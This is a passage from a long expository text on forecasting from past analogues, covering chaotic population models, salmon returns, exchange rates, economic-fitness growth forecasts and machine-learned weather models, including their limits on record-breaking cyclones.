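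Florian Hartig and Carsten Dormann replied that the problem was how the model had been fitted. When they changed the statistical method, the bias in the estimates disappeared, and the correct model forecast better than the nearest neighbours. One standard remedy is to compare model and data over short stretches, restarting the model from the data each time, before chaos makes them diverge.

Hartig and Dormann also compared the badly estimated constants with the true ones for r = 3.7. The bad estimates gave larger errors at short range but smaller errors at long range, which doesn't make them better estimates. Once chaos has erased the information about the starting state, a forecast from the true model is effectively a random state from the attractor, and its typical error is √2 (about 1.4) times the standard deviation of the population. A forecast that always gives the average has an error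 of one standard deviation. The stable but wrong model was roughly forecasting the average, which is what the Navy's analogue maps drifted towards in their second week.

Hartig and Dormann are right that nearest neighbours don't beat the correct model when it is fitted well. Perretti, Munch and Sugihara are right that correct equations don't guarantee a good forecast, and that standard fitting methods can fail without warning. *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* separates this fitting problem from another that Perretti, Munch and Sugihara raised, which they called "the true model myth". A real population doesn't follow the ecologist's equations exactly, and better statistics won't fix that.

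Their simulations couldn't show how much this matters in practice, because the simulated forecaster always had the right equations. Forecasters can also combine the two approaches. In *Forecasting and uncertainty quantification using a hybrid of mechanistic and non-mechanistic models*, Lagergren, Reeder and colleagues compared fitted equations, nearest neighbours and a combination of the two on flour beetle populations.

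### Sockeye salmon

For a wild fish stock, nobody knows the correct model. Sockeye salmon hatch in the rivers and lakes of British Columbia, go to sea, and mostly return to spawn and die at the age of four. Managers of the Fraser River need to know how many will come back, because that number determines how many people may catch. The classic forecast uses the Ricker equation, which relates the number of returning fish R to the number of their parents S:

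R = S·exp(a − bS)

The term a sets how many offspring each parent would have without crowding, and b sets how strongly crowding cuts that number. Adding a term for sea temperature, T, gives R = S·exp(a − bS + cT). This equation assumes that each extra degree multiplies the return by the same factor, however many fish there are.

In 2015 Hao Ye, Sugihara and colleagues compared such equations with nearest-neighbour forecasts for nine Fraser River stocks. The analogues were past years with similar numbers of spawners and, in some versions, similar environmental conditions. The nearest-neighbour forecasts were more accurate. Adding environmental variables significantly improved the nearest-neighbour forecasts but not the Ricker equation. The team also found that sea surface temperature helps to predict the population even though the two have no simple correlation (Quanta Magazine, 2015). Forecasts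 from analogues can allow for warm water being harmful in one situation and harmless in another, which an equation with a single constant c can't do.

This result supports the practical half of the 2013 argument. The Ricker equation is a crude summary of a salmon's life, and here the analogues forecast real data better than it did. But an equation that let the effect of temperature vary with population size might have done as well as the analogues, so the result isn't evidence against better equations.

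The team's method also predicted the 2014 run more precisely than any other, according to Quanta Magazine. This is encouraging but weak evidence on its own, because it covers only one run and one of the methods had to come closest.

Salmon forecasters can't match on many variables, even useful ones, because their records are too short. With about 50 years of data, the closest past year typically lies within about a seventh of each variable's range when matching on two variables, a quarter when matching on three, and nearly half when matching on five.

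### Exchange rates

Exchange rates have longer records than salmon populations, and forecasting them successfully would make money. In 1990 the economists Francis Diebold and James Nason tried to do this with nearest neighbours. They used weekly values of ten major currencies against the dollar from 1973, when governments let their currencies float, to 1987. They looked for past cases in which the recent changes in the rate were similar. They then fitted a regression to the nearest cases, with more weight on the closer ones, and forecast later weeks that the regression had not used.

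The rival was "no change", the economists' name for persistence. Nearest neighbours did not beat it for these currencies in any dependable way.

Noise, high dimension and changing behaviour could each explain this result. They would leave different traces:

| Question | Mostly noise | High dimension | Changing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close are the best matches? | Close, but their successors scatter | Distant | Close |
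| What does a longer library do? | Soon stops helping | Helps, but very slowly | Can make forecasts worse |
| Does a recent library beat an older one of the same length? | No | No | Yes |

Fourteen years contain about 700 weeks, so the best match for the last three weekly changes typically lies within about a ninth of the range, which is fairly close. The search therefore failed even though similar weeks were available, because those weeks led to different outcomes.

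That could be noise, but a high-dimensional system would look the same if the record left out most of its variables. An exchange rate depends on interest rates, trade, government policy and what traders expect of all three, and two weeks with the same recent changes in the rate may differ in all of these. No analysis of the rate alone can separate the two explanations. Testing them requires adding the missing variables and checking whether the forecasts improve, as they did for salmon when environmental data were added and for COVID-19 when data on variants were added.

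The obvious economic variables don't help much in forecasting exchange rates. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested models built on money supply, interest rates and trade balances. Those models also failed to beat a forecast of "no change" over horizons up to a year, even when Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual later values of these variables. The missing information, if there is any, is probably harder to measure.

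The behaviour of exchange rates may also change over time. In September 1985, for example, five governments agreed to push the dollar down, and nothing in the earlier floating-rate record resembled that. Traders also change the system by learning from it. If past cases reliably showed that a currency would rise by 1 percent next week, traders would buy it and the rise would happen immediately. Comparing recent and older libraries of equal length would reveal this kind of drift, provided that the patterns lasted long enough to appear in a library.

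The weekly changes could have had a small predictable part that went unnoticed. If the changes are pure noise with variance σ², a forecast of "no change" has a mean squared error of σ². Averaging the changes that followed k analogues gives an error of σ²(1 + 1/k), because the average is also noisy. To break even, analogues must therefore predict at least 1/(k + 1) of the variance. With 10 neighbours that is 9 percent, which would be a very large share for a currency. With 50 neighbours it is only 2 percent, but the fiftieth-nearest of 700 weeks lies about four tenths of the range away, too far to be much of an analogue. A library of 14 years therefore can't reveal a real pattern that explains only 1 percent of the variance.

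*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to estimate the highest accuracy any method could reach on a given record. Such an estimate would show whether better methods are worth looking for, but when the record is short and noisy, the shortage of similar cases that limits the forecasts also limits the estimate.

Diebold and Nason's result applies only to the direction of the change. The size is easier to predict, because turbulent weeks tend to follow turbulent weeks and calm weeks follow calm ones. Searching for similar past weeks can therefore help estimate how far the rate is likely to move next week, even when it doesn't help predict the direction.

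## Forecasting economic growth from countries in similar positions

Diebold and Nason had about 700 weeks of exchange rates to search. A forecaster who wants to know a country's income ten years from now has far fewer cases, because fifty years of its history contain only five separate decades. Pooling countries adds cases. If Vietnam today resembles South Korea at some earlier date, the ten years that followed in South Korea can serve as a forecast for Vietnam.

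To compare countries in this way, a group of physicists in Rome described each country's economic position with two numbers: income per person (gross domestic product divided by population) and a measure of exports that they call *fitness*. In *The Heterogeneous Dynamics of Economic Complexity*, Cristelli, Tacchella and Pietronero (2015) found that countries in similar positions later developed similarly in one part of their data and very differently in another.

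### What fitness measures

Education, infrastructure and good institutions help a country grow, but they are hard to measure. Cristelli and colleagues assume that the range of products a country can sell abroad reflects nearly all of them. Their data cover more than 200 countries from 1995 to 2010, with some 5,000 products grouped into 1,131. A country counts as an exporter of a product only if the product's share of its exports is at least as large as the product's share of world exports. If cars make up 10 percent of world exports, for example, they must make up at least 10 percent of a country's exports for it to count as a car exporter.

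The calculation gives each country c a fitness F and each product p a complexity Q:

F(c) = sum of Q(p) over all products that c exports

Q(p) = 1 / [sum of 1/F(c) over all countries that export p]

All values start at 1. Each round ends by dividing the fitnesses by their average and the complexities by theirs, and the rounds repeat until the values settle. Suppose country A exports machines, cloth and ore, B exports cloth and ore, and C exports only ore. After one round their fitnesses are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. After two they are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33, because A now gets extra credit for machines, which nobody else exports, and C gets little for ore, which all three export.

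The second formula gives the weakest exporter the most influence. If three countries with fitnesses of 5, 5 and 0.1 export a product, its complexity before averaging is 1/(0.2 + 0.2 + 10), or about 0.1. Without the weakest exporter it would be 2.5. This keeps the complexity of crude oil low even though the United States, Britain and Norway export it. In *Economic Complexity*, Pietronero, Cristelli and colleagues (2017) compare fitness with an older index that uses simple averages. The older index ranked Qatar 31st and China 42nd in 2015, while fitness ranked China first and Qatar 118th.

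### Where countries stood ten years later

Each country's fitness and income in a given year make one point on a plane, and its history makes a path. Cristelli and colleagues divided the plane into square boxes and drew an arrow in each to show the average move over one year of the countries in it. They left out boxes with fewer than five cases. The result looks like a wind map, with a smooth flow in some places and none in others. They describe four regions:

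| Position on the plane | What happened to countries there |
|---|---|
| Very low fitness | Stuck in poverty, with exports making little difference |
| Low to middling fitness, including most big exporters of natural resources | No clear pattern |
| Middling fitness, with income below what that fitness would suggest | Regular growth that follows fitness |
| High fitness and high income | Regular, but of a different kind from that of emerging economies |

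They call the flow in the first two regions "chaotic-like" and the flow in the last two *laminar*, a term for fluids that move in smooth layers.

To measure the difference, they took every country that stood in a given box in some year and recorded where it was ten years later, on a finer grid with boxes half as wide. If N cases started in a box and ended up in n different boxes, then

C = (n/N − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

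which simplifies to (n − 1)/(N − 1). Cristelli and colleagues call C a measure of concentration, but it is 0 when all the cases end in one box and 1 when each ends in a different one, so it really measures dispersion. Their map accordingly shows 1 − C as the degree of predictability. For ten cases that end in two boxes, C is 0.11. For ten that end in seven, it is 0.67.

The laminar region had low values of C and the chaotic region had higher ones. Other measures of concentration tested divided the plane in the same way.

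The measure doesn't account for how far apart the final boxes are, and it depends on the number of cases. If countries starting in a box were equally likely to end in any of ten boxes, ten cases would occupy about 6.5 of them on average, which gives a C of 0.61. A hundred cases would occupy all ten, and C would fall to 0.09, although the countries would be no more predictable.

The cases are also not independent. With data from 1995 to 2010, a ten-year forecast can start only between 1995 and 2000. A country that stayed in one box throughout counts six times, and its six ten-year periods overlap heavily. Twelve cases that end in two boxes might therefore come from only two countries.

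All the decades also come from the same period of world history, so countries may have moved together because they shared a boom. This problem is worse for regions within one country. *Subnational Analysis of Economic Fitness and Income Dynamic* found laminar flow across the whole plane for Mexico's 32 states from 2004 to 2014, using a version of fitness adapted to regions. The states share a currency, a government and a largest trading partner, which probably explains some of their agreement.

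### The test on 2005 to 2010

Cristelli and colleagues turned the map into a forecasting method called the *selective predictability scheme*. For each box, they calculated the average displacement of past cases from their starting points to their end points, and added it to the present position of the country being forecast. In analogue forecasting terms, this is a locally incremental forecast that uses all the cases in a box as analogues. The scheme is called selective because the forecaster trusts the result only in boxes where past outcomes were concentrated.

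The record was too short to test ten-year forecasts on years outside the library, so they learned five-year displacements from the period 1995 to 2005 and used them to forecast each country's position in 2010 from its position in 2005. The method predicted the correct box more often in the laminar region than in the chaotic one, though they acknowledged that the statistics were very limited.

The laminar region also covers fewer than half of the countries. In slides for a talk on the same work, Cristelli, Tacchella and Pietronero (2014) showed tests on 135 countries in both regions and on the 56 in the laminar region.

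Errors in the fitness forecasts were centred on zero, but the income forecasts were systematically too low. Cristelli and colleagues attributed this to a training period too short to cover a complete economic cycle, and expected the bias to shrink over longer horizons. If world growth speeds up or slows down, forecasts from analogues err in the same direction for every country. Matching countries more closely on the plane or testing more of them over the same five years does not correct this.

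### Chaos or false neighbours?

Cristelli and colleagues offer two explanations for the scattered outcomes. One is that fitness and income are the right variables but follow a chaotic law. The other is that growth in this region depends on many more variables, so countries close together on the plane may be false neighbours.

They favour false neighbours as the explanation. They argue that fitness is the variable that drives growth in the laminar region. In the chaotic region, several outside influences compete with it, and many of the countries there depend on natural resource exports. This is plausible, but it rests on a judgement about economies, not on a test.

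Geometry also counts against chaos. If two variables fix a country's future under an unchanging law, paths on the plane of those variables cannot cross, and a theorem of Henri Poincaré and Ivar Bendixson rules out chaos for any smooth motion of this kind. Lorenz's system avoids this restriction because it has a third dimension, in which trajectories can pass over one another. Chaos with two variables, or even one, as in the logistic map, requires a system that moves in jumps. National income, however, changes more or less continuously, even though statisticians publish it once a year.

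The 2014 slides describe the paths of all countries together as "apparently a mess but not everywhere". Where paths cross, fitness and income alone don't determine where a country goes next. A missing measurable variable could explain the crossings, but so could wars, bad harvests and other random shocks, or changes over time in the law that governs the paths.

A made-up example shows how much of the scatter a missing variable can explain. Two countries have the same low fitness and the same income of $10,000 per person. Oil provides half of the first country's income and none of the second's. Over five years, income from oil rises by 50 percent in a boom or falls by 40 percent in a slump, while all other income grows by 10 percent.

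| Country | After an oil boom | After an oil slump |
|---|---|---|
| Oil exporter | $13,000 | $8,500 |
| Country without oil | $11,000 | $11,000 |

On the plane, all four cases start at the same point, and their average outcome is $10,875. This is a good forecast for the country without oil and a poor one for the exporter, whichever way the oil market goes. If the forecaster adds a third axis for the share of oil in the economy, the country without oil is matched only with others like it, and its outcomes agree. The exporter's outcomes are still $4,500 apart because of what the oil market did afterwards, which nobody knew at the start. So the missing variable explains part of the dispersion, and the rest remains even with perfect matches.

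Shrinking the boxes would help distinguish the explanations. If the scatter comes from chaos, countries that start closer together stay together for longer, so outcomes over a fixed period should be more concentrated in smaller boxes. If it comes from false neighbours or random shocks, countries in even the smallest box would still scatter. Cristelli and colleagues report that the two regions appeared with boxes of various sizes, but this doesn't show whether the scatter within the chaotic region shrank with the boxes. Halving the side of a box leaves only about a quarter of the cases in it, so the test would soon run out of countries.

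### Weighting analogues by distance

Boxes have an obvious drawback, because a country near the edge of one is compared with cases on the far side of it and not with closer ones next door. Later versions of the scheme centre the search on the country itself. Angelini, Gabrielli and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting the countries' gross domestic product growth*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw cases at random from the library, with repetition, until there are as many draws as cases. Cases near the present position have a higher chance of selection, which falls with distance along a bell curve.
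2. Average the changes that followed the selected cases.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Use the mean of the 1,000 averages as the forecast, and their standard deviation as its uncertainty.

*Complexity of products* (2018), by Angelini and Tiziana Di Matteo, shows that with many repetitions the result becomes a standard statistical method, *Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression*. One can then skip the random draws and calculate the forecast directly:

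forecast = (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …), with wₖ = exp(−dₖ²/2σ²)

Here dₖ is the distance to case k, δₖ is the change that followed it, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. For example, if three analogues lie at distances of 0.5σ, σ and 2σ and were followed by annual growth of 6, 4 and 1 percent, their weights are 0.88, 0.61 and 0.14, and the forecast is 4.8 percent.

The standard deviation of the averages understates how far a single country may stray from the forecast. If 100 equally weighted analogues had growth rates that typically differed from their mean by 3 percentage points, the averages would vary by only about 0.3 points. That smaller figure measures the uncertainty in the mean, and a single country's growth would still typically differ from the mean by 3 points.

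A country's growth rate also tends to persist, so in 2018 Tacchella and co-workers added a version that combines the analogue forecast with the country's own recent growth. They weight each part by one divided by its standard deviation. If the analogues give 5 percent with a standard deviation of 1, and recent growth was 8 percent with a standard deviation of 2, the combined forecast is (5/1 + 8/2)/(1/1 + 1/2), or 6 percent.

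An earlier test of a similar mixture offers a clue about false neighbours. Cristelli, Tacchella and colleagues made five-year forecasts in a World Bank working paper, *On the predictability of growth*, and Pietronero and colleagues reproduce the average errors, in percentage points of annual growth:

| Method | All countries | Laminar region | Chaotic region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogues alone | 2.01 | 1.81 | 2.26 |
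| Analogues and the country's own trend | 1.97 | 1.94 | 2.08 |

Adding the trend reduced the error in the chaotic region and raised it in the laminar one. This would be expected if the plane leaves out important variables only in the chaotic region. A country's recent growth would reflect those variables there, as earlier readings do in a delay vector, but would mostly add noise in the laminar region, where fitness and income are already enough. However, the differences are small and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

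Xu and colleagues call paths in the chaotic region "nearly unpredictable", but the average forecast error there was only a quarter larger than in the laminar region. Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which did not use fitness, were also more accurate in the laminar region, so the division seems to reflect differences between the countries as well as the method.

### Comparisons with the IMF

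The IMF publishes growth forecasts up to five years ahead for nearly every country. Its country teams use large amounts of data and make assumptions specific to each country, whereas the fitness method applies the same procedure to every country, using two numbers for each.

In the World Bank study, the average error was 2.01 points for the analogue forecasts and 2.03 for the IMF's. The gap was wider on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily (2.64 against 3.05), so the analogue method's main advantage was that it made fewer very bad forecasts. Tacchella, Mazzilli and Pietronero (2018) then reported in *A dynamical systems approach to gross domestic product forecasting* that a newer version was more than 25 percent more accurate than the IMF at five years. However, *Economic Complexity* (2019), a later paper from the Rome group, calls the method's forecasts only "slightly better"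 than the IMF's.

A separate research group, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2022), later tested the method in *Forecasting countries' gross domestic product from patent data*. They made 223 forecasts for three periods, 2008 to 2013, 2009 to 2014 and 2010 to 2015, training the scheme on the ten years before each. They also tried replacing fitness with a measure of how widely other countries cite a country's patents, based on 1.4 million patents at the European Patent Office. A country scores h on this measure if at least h of the countries that cite it are themselves cited by h or more countries.

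| Five-year forecasts | Average error of the analogues | Average error of the IMF | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank study, fitness and income | 2.01 | 2.03 | 1% |
| World Bank study, with the country's own trend | 1.97 | 2.03 | 3% |
| Ye and colleagues, fitness and income | 2.17 | 3.22 | 33% |
| Ye and colleagues, patents and income | 2.04 | 3.22 | 37% |

The analogues did about equally well in both studies, but the IMF's error was more than 50% larger in the second. The size of the analogues' advantage therefore depends mostly on how badly the IMF forecast growth for the countries and years studied.

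The IMF is probably a weak benchmark at this range. Celasun, Mrkaic and colleagues (2021), in an evaluation for the IMF, found that its forecasts for two to five years ahead were too optimistic on average between 2004 and 2017. In up to half of countries, they were less accurate than assuming the recent average growth rate. Hellwig, in another IMF working paper, found that at long horizons the IMF's forecasts were little better than predicting the world's historical average growth rate for every country. Any method that forecasts moderate growth for most countries should beat them.

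Ye and colleagues improved most on the IMF's forecasts for Belarus, Egypt, Tunisia, Ukraine and Russia. For Egypt, the IMF's average error was 4.9 points and the patent version's was 0.4. Egypt and Tunisia had revolutions in 2011, and Russia and Ukraine were in conflict from 2014. Nobody could have foreseen these events from export or patent data, so the analogues probably did well there because their forecasts were lower to begin with.

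Forecasts using patents beat those using fitness by 0.13 points, which is too little to rank them because the three periods overlap and amount to less than two separate ones. Outcomes were also fairly concentrated across the whole patent plane, with no chaotic region. But Ye and colleagues accepted boxes with as few as three countries, and they had enough data to forecast only about 70 countries and regions. European patent records also cover firms outside Europe less fully.

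Tacchella and colleagues found that their forecast errors were uncorrelated with the IMF's, which would make the two kinds of forecast worth combining. If one forecast has errors 25 percent smaller than the other, and neither has a systematic bias, the best weighted average of the two has errors about 20 percent smaller than the better forecast. The lack of correlation is surprising because an unexpected recession should make both forecasts too high. If it holds up in later data, it would be a more useful result than being slightly more accurate than the IMF.

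### A third variable, and China

There are only about 200 countries to search, so each added variable makes close analogues harder to find. Angelini and colleagues tested whether a third variable would still improve the forecasts. They calculated a *technological fitness* by applying the same algorithm to patents, with categories of technology in place of products. They made forecasts one to nine years ahead for periods ending between 2013 and 2017. As a baseline, they assumed that each country would repeat its last growth rate.

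| Years ahead | Most accurate on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | No clear winner, with the baseline about as good as most analogue forecasts |
| 2 to 4 | Income, fitness and technological fitness together |
| 5 to 9 | Income alone |

All the analogue forecasts easily beat the baseline beyond one year, but they differed little in accuracy. When Angelini and colleagues resampled their 406 forecasts, each model's average error varied by more than the gaps between the models' averages.

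The comparisons with the IMF also use a five-year horizon. If income alone does as well as income and fitness together at that horizon, some of the advantage over the IMF comes from averaging the growth of countries at a similar income, whatever they export. *Optimizing Economic Complexity* (2025) reports a regression on growth over two decades in which starting income alone explained 9 percent of the differences between countries, and income combined with an index of export complexity explained 23 percent. This doesn't show that export complexity improves forecasts, because the regression describes the same data to which it was fitted. Adding variables always improves such a fit, but it may not improve forecasts of later years.

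An average over all countries can hide gains for some of them. Adding technological fitness improved forecasts most for rich, diversified economies, which already export nearly every kind of product and so have almost the same fitness. It slightly worsened forecasts for many countries in the middle. Among oil producers, it improved them for Bahrain but not for Saudi Arabia, whose income depends more on raw materials.

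China and India are the clearest example. They have similar fitness and income, so searching for analogues with those two variables gives them similar forecasts, but China grew much faster. China also had far higher technological fitness, so adding that variable separated the two countries in the search. For most of the period, the forecasts for China were better with all three variables than with any other combination, though they were still too low. Adding technological fitness made no real difference to the forecasts for India.

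Angelini and colleagues explain that the third variable pulled China closer to "previous analogues of high-growth China". Part of the forecast therefore came from China's own earlier boom, so the improvement may not show that the variable exposed a false neighbour. Forecasting that past growth will continue works well until that growth ends. The third variable also stopped improving the forecasts for China after the 2008 financial crisis. Overlapping four-year periods from one country can't show whether technological fitness would identify the next fast-growing economy.

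Forecasts for China had already tested this approach. In 2014 the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers argued that growth above 6 percent rarely lasts much more than a decade, and that China's should be expected to fall towards the world average of about 2 percent. Pietronero and colleagues disagreed in 2017, when China was growing at 6.9 percent. They rejected Brazil, whose boom had ended abruptly in the 1980s, as an analogue because it had much lower fitness than China, despite a similar income. They suggested Japan at an earlier date instead, and forecast "some years of fast growth" until China's income caught up with its fitness.

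This reasoning goes beyond the analogue method. According to the 2015 study, countries were not converging on a line where income matches fitness, at least between 1995 and 2010, and a country's distance from that line does not directly measure its potential to grow. China's official growth rate has since slowed to around 5 percent, so the boom has not continued, but growth has not collapsed as some commentators feared. The 2017 forecast gave no rate or date, so it is hard to score.

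### When the whole world changes pace

The analogue forecasts made in 2015 used data from 1995 to 2005 to forecast 2010, and they were too low. Those made in 2024 were too high on average. They covered periods that ended between 2013 and 2017, and their library included the boom years before the financial crisis. Angelini and colleagues found that errors rose after 2008 for almost all countries. A longer library helps only if the future resembles the average of the past, and the shift from forecasts that were too low to ones that were too high suggests that it did not.

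These tests all end by 2017, so none of them includes the pandemic. A library from 1996 to 2017 contains one worldwide recession, in 2009, and no year in which governments deliberately closed much of the economy. If a country ended a five-year period 5 percent poorer than it would otherwise have been, its annual growth over that period would be about one percentage point lower. That is half the method's typical error, and it would have shifted the forecast errors for most countries in the same direction. Forecasts for countries in the laminar region would also have been affected, since the concentrated outcomes there came from years without such a shock.

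## States without precedent and machine-learned weather models

Growth forecasts go wrong when the world economy does something that isn't in the library of past states, and weather forecasts face the same problem when a city breaks its heat record. Some physicists expected forecasts from past data to fail even on ordinary days. Angelo Vulpiani co-wrote three papers between 2012 and 2018 arguing that data alone would not be enough to forecast a system as complicated as the weather.

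Hosni and Vulpiani made the most direct argument against forecasting from data alone in 2017. They wrote that any such forecast assumes that similar conditions have similar consequences and that a system will go on behaving as it has. They argued that even if both assumptions hold, the record is too short once the system has a moderately large dimension. Weather was their main example, and they advised combining equations with data. A year later, Baldovin and colleagues wrote that a computer might one day derive the equations from the data without help from theory, but they called this a "grand goal" that was still far off.

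### Networks in daily use

Neural networks that forecast global weather began to appear in 2022. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its own network, AIFS, into full operation on 25 February 2025. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*. The network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Feeding that prediction back in gives the next six hours, and 40 such steps make a ten-day forecast.

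ECMWF first trained the network to forecast a single six-hour step, using the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2022. It then trained the network on forecasts of up to 72 hours, in which each later step started from the network's previous prediction, and compared them with its daily analyses for 2016 to 2022. Training takes about three days, and a ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

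The network contains no equations of motion. An early version sometimes forecast negative rainfall, or more rain from showers than in total. Moldovan and colleagues added a final step that rules out both, and the rainfall forecasts improved substantially.

Other weather services have followed. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the German network, which has been in full use since 2 March 2026. It has a finer grid, with points 13 kilometres apart, and forecasts in three-hour steps.

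*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of learned and physical weather models run by the World Meteorological Organization, to which eleven forecasting centres contributed. The models made ten-day forecasts from 122 starting dates, three days apart, in 2024, a year chosen to avoid the networks' training data. ECMWF's model had the smallest typical error in temperature at the 500-millibar level among the physical models. Networks that closely copied GraphCast, a 2023 design, did about as well, and ECMWF's own network did better.

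The Chinese weather service's network had the smallest errors after day 7, but it did so by smoothing the weather. Suppose a storm will pass over either town A or town B, with even odds, and lower the pressure there by 10 millibars. A forecast that picks one town is either exactly right or wrong by 10 at both, so its squared errors add up to 100 on average. If the forecast is instead a drop of 5 at both towns, the squared errors always add up to 50, so it scores better even though it shows a weak, wide storm that can't happen.

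All the networks in the comparison had too little wind energy in patterns smaller than about 2,000 kilometres, and the Chinese one had too little in patterns up to about 8,000 kilometres. The Navy's averages of ten analogues were too weak for much the same reason. Three centres have tried steering a physical model towards a network's large-scale forecast, which restores the detail. This raised the error of the Canadian and British versions by 0.1 to 0.2 degrees, to about the level of ECMWF's physical model.

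### Small areas repeat themselves

Van den Dool estimated that finding a close match for a hemisphere would take about 10³⁰ years of records. ECMWF trained its network on 44 years, which is enough because the network doesn't need to match the whole state. Weather moving at 75 kilometres an hour travels 450 kilometres in six hours, so the next state at a point depends mostly on conditions within a few hundred kilometres. A network can learn how a patch of that size changes and apply that to every patch on the map. At the next step, the weather entering each patch comes from the forecasts for its neighbours, as in van den Dool's limited-area matching.

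About 200 circles with a radius of 900 kilometres would cover the area of the Earth, so 44 years of daily maps give about 16,000 maps of the globe but 3.2 million maps of patches. By the record-length formula, 16,000 states are enough to find a match within a tenth of the range in about four dimensions, and 3.2 million are enough in six or seven. The true gain in data is smaller, because neighbouring patches have related weather and a patch in the Arctic is a poor analogue for one in the tropics. But a network can work with looser matches, because it fits a rule to all its examples instead of copying the nearest one.

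The German network's design partly fits this account. Each point of its coarser internal grid gathers information from 24 nearby points on the weather map. The network also learns to predict changes rather than states, like a locally incremental analogue forecast. But its internal grid has long-distance links as well as short ones, and about three quarters of its parameters belong to particular places or links on the map, so it doesn't apply the same rule everywhere.

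Researchers can test whether a rule learned in one place works in another. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, built a regional system called ObsCast. Its first part reconstructs current conditions by applying a single network to a small window around each point. They trained this network on data from some weather stations and withheld others. The table shows how much smaller its errors were than those of the US weather service's hourly analysis.

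| Variable | Stations used in training | Stations kept aside |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| Wind speed | 31.8% | 17.5% |
| Humidity | 34.5% | 31.5% |

The rule carries over to new places but loses about half its advantage for temperature and wind. This test involves reconstructing present conditions, which is easier than forecasting.

GraphCast predicted Dubai's 2024 rainfall well, although nothing like it had happened there before. Pedram Hassanzadeh, a co-author of a study of the event, says in Smart Cities Dive's *Can AI accurately predict weather?* (2026) that neural networks can forecast an event without precedent in one region if similar events have occasionally occurred in another. One event is weak evidence, but an experiment with tropical cyclones, described below, supports the same conclusion.

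### How much physics is in the training data

Vulpiani and his co-authors could fairly reply that none of these networks learned from data alone. The networks were trained on decades of reanalysis, which is produced partly by a physical model, and most of them also start each forecast from an analysis made in the same way.

The quality of those analyses matters a great deal. Smith, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning*, trained a global network on eight years of data, using detailed American analyses for the United States and coarser ones elsewhere. Over the United States, its four-day forecasts of near-surface wind and temperature were about as accurate as one-day forecasts from the US global physical model. Smith and colleagues attribute the gain entirely to the better analyses. When they started the network from the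 coarser analysis instead, its wind forecast was just as good after one six-hour step, so the network had learned to correct the poorer starting state. In Europe, where it had no detailed analyses to learn from, it was only modestly more accurate than the physical model.

A proper test of the claim about data has to leave the physical model out of both the training and the starting state. ECMWF has tried this in research it calls direct observation prediction. In *An update on AI–DOP* (2025), McNally, Lessig and colleagues reported the first skilful medium-range forecasts made from observations alone. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2026 that such systems, with grids of around 100 kilometres, were still well behind the operational physical models. More recent global models, including *WeatherNext 3* (2026), also use raw observations. ECMWF is also testing whether a network trained on observations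 can reconstruct past weather without the traditional method, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*. If it can, future networks could learn from a long record that no physical model has shaped.

ObsCast is the clearest counterexample so far. Its first half makes maps, and its second half learns from them to make forecasts. The forecasts use the last six hours of readings from stations, satellites, radar and weather balloons. Neither half uses data from a physical model. ObsCast's errors over the United States were smaller than those of three operational physical models in nearly every comparison of temperature, wind and humidity near the ground, up to 18 hours ahead. When checked against station readings, the best American model was slightly more accurate for temperature after 14 hours. ObsCast's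 rain forecasts were clearly better for only four to eight hours.

Compared with that American model, it was weakest along the Canadian border, where errors grew because the system had too little information about incoming weather. Van den Dool's 25 forecast points had the same problem at the upwind edge.

ObsCast refutes the strong form of the claim for forecasts up to 18 hours ahead over a well-observed country. For ten-day forecasts, the best networks still learn from reanalyses, which is close to the mixture of equations and data that Hosni and Vulpiani recommended. They were right that searching for a past match to the whole state is hopeless, but they did not consider how much a method could gain by learning from small parts of the state.

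### Storms stronger than any in the library

An average of successors can't be more extreme than the most extreme successor in the library. A neural network has no such built-in limit, since it could learn from moderate storms how storms strengthen and apply this to stronger ones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network does this. A *gray swan* is a physically possible event so rare that it isn't in the record.

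Researchers trained five versions of a network called FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. To remove strong cyclones, they left out every map with a sea-level pressure below 988 millibars in the tropics, which roughly corresponds to storms of Category 3 and above. They trained each version five times from different random starting values, making 25 networks, and then forecast all 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 millibars.

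| Left out of the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A quarter of the maps at random, but none with strong cyclones | About the same |
| Strong cyclones everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 millibars |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific or the North Atlantic only | Storms strengthened in the ocean concerned, many to well below 970 millibars |

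The second version shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure. The third version was as good as the first at forecasting ordinary weather and the paths of cyclones, so routine scores would not have revealed the failure. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, the network predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all 255 forecasts from this version started from such a storm, and the predicted pressure stayed above 980 millibars for five days.

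Mid-latitude storms often have pressures below 988 millibars, and the third version's training data included many such storms. They didn't help it forecast tropical cyclones, because mid-latitude storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released by condensing vapour. A mid-latitude storm that matched a tropical cyclone only in pressure would therefore be a misleading analogue.

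The fourth row is the best evidence that patches from elsewhere can replace missing ones. A network trained without any strong western Pacific cyclones could forecast them from examples in other oceans. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms tested, it did about as well as the network trained on everything. It probably did worse on the others because its training data included fewer strong storms overall.

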